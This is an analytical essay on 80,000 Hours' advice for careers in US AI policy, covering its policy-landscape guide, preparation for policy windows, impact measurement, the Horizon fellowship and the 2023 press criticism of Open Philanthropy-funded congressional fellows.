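80,000 Hours suggested that readers consider shortening their "impact-payoff horizons", meaning the time between starting work and doing some good. This advice is awkward for people in policy, because the organisation had told them to accept slow career progress and a high chance of achieving little. They may also need to gain influence well before AGI arrives, because an official who becomes influential only a year beforehand may find that other people have already settled the main rules.

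A forum reader who regretted the change argued that if transformative AI is five years away, people who have spent their careers reducing nuclear risk need to do their most effective work now, whether or not they believe the forecast. A staff member agreed that work on nuclear risk was still important and hoped 80,000 Hours could help them see how short timelines might affect it.

In AI policy, a committee aide with ten years' experience is more useful over five years than a student who has just chosen a degree. 80,000 Hours accepts that older people can often contribute sooner, and tries to reach them through its advisers and videos. But it aims its website, where it publishes most of its written policy advice, mainly at the younger end of its 18-to-45 audience.

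### A guide to Washington

80,000 Hours published *The US AI policy landscape*, its guide to American AI policy, on 17 November 2025. The older US article had mostly argued that readers should work in government. The new guide takes that for granted and helps them choose an employer using five heuristics: building career capital, working backwards from the issues they consider most important, finding institutions with real influence, preparing for policy windows, and considering their personal fit.

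Working backwards means choosing a danger first, then the policy tools that might reduce it, then a job. Someone most worried about misuse could work on liability rules or on insurance that rewards companies for better safeguards. Someone who fears that AI will take over might try to require safety tests before deployment, or fund research that makes systems easier to audit. In the 2023 article, 80,000 Hours had already listed broad aims for AI policy and topics to work on, so the guide mainly adds a way to get from an aim to a job. It offers these pairings only as examples and does not rank the dangers or tools by importance.

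The guide covers five kinds of institution. Influence can come from legal powers or from persuasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, can stop companies from exporting advanced chips. White House offices cannot pass laws, but they can push agencies towards the president's priorities.

| Institution | What its staff can do | Main drawback | Where 80,000 Hours would look first |
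|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Set priorities across government and respond to a crisis within hours | Short, intense jobs that often depend on who is president | The budget, national security and science offices, the Vice President's office and the White House Office |
| Federal departments | Write detailed rules, test AI systems and fund research | Slow hiring and cautious bureaucracies | Departments such as Commerce and Defense |
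| Congress | Pass national laws and set the budget | Few bills pass on their own | Committees, the Senate and the majority party |
| State governments | Legislate quickly and set precedents | Congress can override them | California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | Supply ideas, arguments and future officials | No formal power, and sporadic results | Groups with good connections to policymakers |

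80,000 Hours has kept editing the guide, which now covers events up to January 2026, including a December 2025 executive order aimed at weakening state AI laws. It also seems to have added a warning that people can limit their options by becoming too closely associated with one party or set of issues. The forum copy doesn't include this warning, and the sentence after it was reworded to fit. The warning gives anyone planning a government career another reason to avoid public advocacy, although 80,000 Hours adds that such associations can often be worth it.

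The first heuristic also moves the advice back towards general preparation. In July 2023, 80,000 Hours suggested that experience directly related to AI might be better. In its 2025 guide, it warns beginners against "tunnel vision on AI policy roles" and says that many good first jobs have little to do with AI. An intern in Congress will probably spend much of her time answering phones, but she will learn how Congress works and meet people who can help her later.

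### Preparing for a policy window

The main argument for this preparation is that opportunities in policy are brief and hard to predict. A policy window is a short period in which an issue is on the political agenda and major change becomes possible. A crisis can open one suddenly. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance and police powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

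Six weeks is too short to learn a subject and earn lawmakers' trust, so the people best able to influence such a law already have the expertise and trust they need. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about COVID-19, when biosecurity specialists quickly became trusted advisers on major decisions. It recommends building expertise and contacts before an issue becomes prominent, and keeping them broad enough to use in several places, because nobody knows which offices will matter most in five years.

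This is a better reason to prepare than the one Brundage and Flynn gave. They wanted people to wait because nobody knew which policies were good, but an aide has to prepare for a policy window even if excellent proposals already exist. She also doesn't need to judge when the field has learned enough, because the timing will be obvious if a serious AI accident leads Congress to demand a bill within weeks.

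The historical cases make preparation look more reliable than it is, because in each one a policy window did open. They leave out the many specialists who have spent their careers on dangers that never caused a crisis. A law passed quickly also isn't necessarily a good one, and people who want to ban AI research can prepare for the same window as people who want to exempt it from all regulation.

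80,000 Hours adjusts its advice somewhat for readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years. It says they should probably focus on AI earlier while still building career capital, for example by choosing a short or part-time master's degree over a law degree or PhD, applying for fellowships such as Horizon or TechCongress, or taking a job in Congress that requires only a bachelor's degree. In early 2025 it had called AGI by 2030 plausible. On that view, the exception could apply to a large share of its readers, though 80,000 Hours leaves them to decide whether it does.

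80,000 Hours says more clearly in a footnote that it thinks investing in some career capital is often still worthwhile, unless people are confident that AGI is fairly likely by 2027 or earlier. It expects the most important policy moments to come when people first deploy AI powerful enough to lock in certain futures. It also says that people overestimate more often than they underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. This might reassure a nervous student, but it is also a reason to start direct work sooner.

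### The government review of 2026

The current review, *AI policy in the US government*, must have appeared after 18 March 2026, because it refers to a review of electoral politics first published that day. 80,000 Hours has already revised the AI policy review, adding a paragraph on security clearances and a reference to a separate review of policy research.

80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* replaces only part of Fenwick's 2023 review. It divided AI policy into several paths, including government work, policy research, technical governance and advocacy, and sent readers to the general governance review until the new reviews were ready. The list no longer ranks AI policy first as a single career. It labels six paths a "key bottleneck", including technical governance and electoral politics, but not government policy work, policy research or advocacy. Government work is still recommended, but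 80,000 Hours apparently sees a greater shortage of people who can win elections or design technical rules.

In the government review, 80,000 Hours says implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. It uses "implementation" broadly, to include drafting sound rules and steering them through disputes between agencies. A proposal to test dangerous models does little good if officials define the models badly or can't agree on who should run the tests. The review's position almost reverses Flynn's view in 2017 that implementation was mostly stalled because researchers had not yet worked out what to implement.

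The review's main example, the opioid epidemic, is weak evidence that ideas matter less than implementation. Congress passed major laws against the epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022. The laws mostly dealt with prescription drugs, while illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase. Better administration of the same rules would not have solved that problem. The example is good evidence that policymakers need to revise their ideas as a danger changes, which 80,000 Hours also says about AI.

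Officials who are good at implementing policies can also do harm by implementing bad ones effectively. White House staff have to advance the administration's policies whatever they think of them, and in other parts of government most colleagues will have priorities other than AI safety. 80,000 Hours gives this as one reason government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other AI governance paths. It also warns that people might politicise AI safety by tying it to one ideological camp, and that harmful government policies are much harder to reverse than a mistaken think tank report.

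How hard an AI policy is to reverse depends on whether it is an executive decision or a statute. Trump could roll back Biden's chip controls because a president can undo many executive decisions, but repealing a federal law requires Congress to act. Both good and bad policies are therefore likely to last longer as statutes than as executive orders.

80,000 Hours also gives conflicting advice about the Department of Defense and does not explain the difference. In the 2023 article, it suggested an unrelated job there as useful training, and it ends the November 2025 guide by naming Defense as especially promising. But in the newer government review, it says that there is significant potential for harm there and that it hasn't recommended many of the department's jobs.

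### How long to prepare

The 2019 article, in its 2023 wording, assumes a long career but gives no standard number of years. Bowerman encouraged readers to aim for the Senior Executive Service and political appointments, and warned that reaching them could take a long time. He estimated that the average federal employee in Washington would spend 6% of her career in the Senior Executive Service, which is about two and a half years out of 40. Even someone who was promoted quickly might need a three-year law degree, a one-year fellowship and ten years of promotions. If she started in 2019, she would reach a senior post in 2033.

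The newer guidance gives more weight to the influence people can have early in their careers. 80,000 Hours says that someone who does well in Congress can move from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. It also expects even fairly junior officials to make a difference, because decision-makers often defer to experts. Senior posts still carry more power, but readers have less reason to treat earlier jobs only as training.

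80,000 Hours still recommends many of the same routes, including fellowships, think tanks and starting in a lawmaker's office before moving to a committee. It still advises against entry-level jobs in federal agencies. It now gives more attention to state governments, where jobs are less competitive and one capable person can have more influence. It also suggests working on an election campaign, which can lead to a job in Congress if the candidate wins. The Presidential Management Fellows programme, which Bowerman had recommended, is in 80,000 Hours' earlier copy of the government review but not the later one.

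The advice on degrees is less settled. Bowerman had emphasised leading law, policy and computer science schools. 80,000 Hours now says in its landscape guide that a PhD, which can take more than six years, is generally not worth the time for a policy career. But in the government review it lists PhDs in relevant fields among useful qualifications and says advanced degrees are often required or strongly preferred for senior roles. The value of a prestigious degree also depends on who is president. Under Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in Trump's first term.

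A rough calculation shows how much the length of training matters. A 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and a further 35% chance in the following five years would fit 80,000 Hours' description, though it has not given exact odds. Suppose each chance is spread evenly over its period and three people start preparing in October 2026.

| Route | Ready by | Chance of being ready before AGI |
|---|---|---|
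| Three years in Congress | October 2029 | 79% |
| Two-year master's, then four years in junior jobs | October 2032 | 58% |
| Six-year PhD, then four years in junior jobs | October 2036 | 35% at most |

If influence counts only before AGI arrives, the master's route is better than going straight to Congress only if it makes her at least a third more influential once she is ready. That is plausible if the degree gets her a much better job. The PhD would have to make her more than twice as influential as three years in Congress would.

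## What is known about the results of the advice

Some readers entered AI policy after taking 80,000 Hours' advice, and several credit the advice with the change. The organisation's main published totals don't show how many did so, because they combine AI policy with all the other careers it recommends. There is much better evidence that people took the jobs than that they improved any policy.

### Counting changed careers

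In notes to its 2018 annual review, 80,000 Hours described Carina Prunkl, who planned to become an academic in the philosophy of physics until its research made her aware of AI governance. She applied for advice and later joined the Future of Humanity Institute to work on the ethics and governance of AI. Caleb W, a policy adviser in the New Zealand government, already wanted to reduce existential risk when he applied. He went on to a master's in security studies at Georgetown, hoping to work on US policy afterwards. He thought there was a less than 50% chance he would have taken that path without 80,000 Hours.

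80,000 Hours identified "significant plan changes" through online surveys and by asking the people it advised. It counted one when someone said they had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then scored the change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much the person's impact had increased. Becoming an AI strategy researcher at a leading institute might score 100, while an entry-level policy job might score 10, often because the person had roughly a 10% chance of reaching a 100-point position.

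A reader who followed the advice to prepare could earn points for 80,000 Hours years before influencing any policy. The organisation tried to allow for this by giving lower scores to people who had not yet contributed to their field and by reducing the score of anyone who dropped their plan. In the most valuable cases, it also interviewed the person and typically asked relevant organisations and its own donors to estimate the value of the change.

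80,000 Hours later adopted a simpler test, which counts people who took a different job or course and would have had at least a 30% chance of not doing so without 80,000 Hours. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 respondents said the organization had increased their impact, and 266 of them met this test. 80,000 Hours caused about 80 of these changes if the chance was 30% for all 266 people, and about 160 if it averaged 60%. They work on many different problems, so only a fraction of them are in AI policy.

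Self-reports can overstate the effect because people cannot observe the careers they would otherwise have had. People who still like an organisation are also more likely to answer its survey than people who took its advice and were disappointed. Several organisations can also claim credit for the same person's career. 80,000 Hours reported that 59% of respondents to the 2022 survey said the Centre for Effective Altruism had influenced their career plans too, although 61% named 80,000 Hours as the most influential resource. Of 22 people who reported a 10-point change in 2018, eight had first heard of 80,000 Hours through the effective altruism community, where they might have encountered the same arguments about AI anyway.

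Surveys can also miss officials who got the advice from a friend, or who read one article years ago and forgot it. Staff at 80,000 Hours say that, on average, about two years pass between someone first hearing of the organisation and making an important career change, so many people who discovered it through the June 2023 career review would not have shown up in the results until 2025.

80,000 Hours measured its impact in most detail through case studies. The staff member who had run its impact evaluation until late 2022 wrote that these lagged by years, took hundreds of hours to produce and captured only a small part of the organisation's impact. Raters often disagreed with each other about the same case and could disagree with their own earlier scores. People answering questions from 80,000 Hours staff might also have wanted to please them. The organisation last analysed the case studies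 in 2020, according to a statement of its own that Koehler quoted, so they don't show how the people it had told to prepare fared once politicians took an interest in AI. Outsiders can't easily check the results because, as 80,000 Hours told a forum reader, much of the data contains personal details or belongs to other organisations.

More recent figures cover more people but in less depth. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 34% of respondents to the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community named the organisation among the largest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections. The survey reaches people who identify with the community, and many officials do not. The organisation also knew of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity through its job board in 2024. It thought its tracking might miss up to two-thirds of the true number. Since 2023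 it had drawn up lists of candidates for employers in 491 searches, and it had learned of 24 placements in which this made some difference. It warned that keeping the review brief had made the review more positive than it would otherwise have been.

### What the job board shows

The job board is better evidence of how the field grew. In 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), Fenwick counted an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, a rise of 67%. Demand for policy skills increased after mid-2023 and stayed high through 2024, though research remained the skill employers wanted most. Nonprofits usually posted the most jobs, but companies and government bodies briefly overtook them in early 2024.

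The timing fits 80,000 Hours' claim in 2023 that opportunities in policy were opening up, but 80,000 Hours also chooses which jobs its board lists. The board's total vacancies rose only 6%, from 5,210 in 2023 to 5,498 in 2024, while AI jobs rose from about 15% of the total to about 23%. Probably employers created many more AI jobs and 80,000 Hours staff, who had become more worried about AI, also looked harder for them. Fenwick acknowledged that 80,000 Hours had got better at adding jobs, and that as a nonprofit it might be best at spotting openings in other nonprofits.

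Later job board figures will be harder to compare with earlier ones. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. This change will raise AI's share of the board even if employers create no new jobs.

The number of vacancies is also a poor guide to how many people work in a field. Employers with 100 staff between them advertise about 25 posts a year if people stay for four years, and about 50 if they stay for two. The board doesn't show how many people applied for each job, or whether the person hired did any good. It also misses political appointments and senior posts that employers fill through their contacts. Employers often told 80,000 Hours they would love to hire people with many years or decades of experience, but few advertisements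 asked for that.

Most of the AI jobs were for people with one to nine years' experience, and few were for beginners. This supports the advice to build career capital first, at least for readers who want a job listed on the board. Outreach was the skill in least demand, which fits 80,000 Hours' remark in 2023 that there were few openings in advocacy. But the jobs nonprofits advertise depend on what their donors will pay for, so a lack of advocacy jobs isn't good evidence that the field needs no advocates.

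*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, a forum analysis of three years of AI safety jobs on the job board, found that leadership posts most often called for management combined with operations, strategy or policy skills, and that research and technical skills mattered much less. Someone who followed the 2017 guide's emphasis on research would have been well prepared to join an AI policy organisation but less prepared to run one.

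### The Horizon fellowships

The effects of preparation are easier to trace at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical specialists in Washington. Remco Zwetsloot was part of the team that launched CSET and helped recruit its staff in 2019. He found that people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy were risky to hire, and that there were few programmes to send them to. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that this gave him the idea for what became Horizon.

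Open Philanthropy, which is also 80,000 Hours' largest donor, incubated the Horizon fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent $2.66 million in its first year of independence. By late 2023, its other supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

Fellows begin with about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for a full-time placement of one or two years. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. Zwetsloot kept the pay well below what technology companies offered because he wanted people who would accept a government salary afterwards.

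The Horizon fellowship has grown quickly. *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, lists more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and another 35 in training or placement in 2026. In July 2026, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* invited students to apply for the 2027 class. 80,000 Hours recommends the fellowship, but these totals do not show how many fellows joined because of its advice.

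Nearly all the evidence on what happens to fellows afterwards comes from Horizon or its supporters. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated evaluation for donors, reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows at that point. The later advertisement claims only that "a large majority" stayed. Either result is impressive, but Horizon selects people who already want a public-service career, and some of them would have entered public service without the fellowship. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence.

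Some of the work had little to do with advanced AI. One early fellow helped run the federal programme that gave out free COVID tests and masks. Another worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds American chip factories and some AI research. The committee then hired that fellow full-time. Bowerman had recommended roughly this career in 2019, in which someone earns trust on other subjects and is already working in government when AI comes up.

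### The press criticism of 2023

On 13 October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy's money was paying more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who were helping Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Days later Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

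One complaint was about conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from.

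Critics also disliked the policies they expected the network to promote. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy, and that licences would protect the companies already in the lead. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought Congress might be swayed without knowing about the conflicts of interest.

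Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the organisation was not actively involved in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and gave Open Philanthropy no shares. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and leave small ones alone, though Bordelon found many experts who disagreed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had spoken out against licences that June, so the company was not united behind them.

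These replies answer the charge of greed better than the charge of undue influence. Someone who gives away all his profits can still want a particular law, and Stretton's rule would also exclude fellows with such a funder. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, so the document does not prove that the programme chose fellows for their beliefs. But it does suggest that Open Philanthropy hoped for more than a general improvement in the government's technical knowledge.

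"Covert" was too strong a word for the fellowships. Bordelon learned of many placements from Horizon's website, and Open Philanthropy wrote openly that fellows would help draft legislation. But a voter reading about a senator's AI bill probably would not have known who paid the aide working on it. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That split makes a partisan scheme unlikely, but it is little evidence of whether the fellows shared a view of AI.

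Other funders also supported fellows in government, whose salaries nonprofits may pay under a 1970 law. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Bordelon (2023) reported in December that large technology companies were helping to pay AI staff in Congress through a science nonprofit. Supporters and critics of Horizon agreed that such fellowships had spread largely because Congress had too few technical experts of its own. Zwetsloot hoped the government would eventually hire enough experts to make his programme unnecessary.

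### Whether preparing first paid off

Some of the best testimony that preparation worked came from opponents of Open Philanthropy's network. Raji complained that people in the network were "so organized" and much more coordinated than the civil rights and consumer groups on her side. Venkatasubramanian called it a smart move to reach students early, because views formed then last a long time. He also thought Congress might give AI only one period of serious attention, which is close to 80,000 Hours' reason for having people in place beforehand. Both were criticising the whole network, of which 80,000 Hours' readers were only a part, and both had reason to stress its power.

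That July, Ezra Klein complained that people who feared advanced AI had neglected Washington. He and the Politico critics could both be right, though their claims seem to conflict. A few dozen well-placed specialists may look formidable to a rival with less money and still be far too few to reach most of the offices that matter.

The quiet approach also did some political damage. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, emailed several members of a rival network of policy groups a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson said the document was not yet final, which is a normal reason to hold back a draft. But after Politico printed the email, it looked like evidence of a hidden campaign. Critics would have found it harder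 to call the idea secret if supporters of licensing had argued for it openly from the start.

Public argument increased soon afterwards, at least among professionals. A week after the Politico article, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded groups had appeared in recent months, most of them linked to effective altruism, and that some were pushing for limits on advanced models. Donors could set up think tanks within months, but a public movement takes longer, and 80,000 Hours had noted that summer that no large one existed. Its advice to learn first may have contributed to that absence, as may the public's lack of interest in advanced AI before ChatGPT, but nobody can test what different advice would have done.

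The same difficulty affects any estimate of what one person achieved. Suppose 100 officials credit 80,000 Hours with their careers, but each had a 60% chance of entering policy anyway. The advice would then have added 40 people. If equally good candidates would otherwise have filled half of those 40 posts, the advice improved the staffing of 20. Estimating its effect would also require knowing whether those 20 people changed any policy and whether the changes did any good.

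Adding up everyone's claims of impact can exaggerate the total. In its 2018 notes, 80,000 Hours gave the example of a career change worth 50 units, on which one group spent 49 hours and another spent one. If the change needed both groups' help, each could claim all 50 units. If either group's help would have been enough on its own, neither could claim any. A law raises the same problem on a larger scale, because the researcher who proposed it, the aide who drafted it and the senator who sponsored it may all truthfully say that it would have failed without them.

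Outsiders often cannot find out who did the work. When Bordelon asked whether Blumenthal's fellow was helping with the licensing plan, the senator's spokesperson would not say. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said that Heinrich decided his own policy and that his fellow always worked under senior staff. An aide might also quietly talk her office out of proposing a harmful rule. Bowerman's interviewees thought this kind of success was the most common, but it will not appear in any survey or news report.
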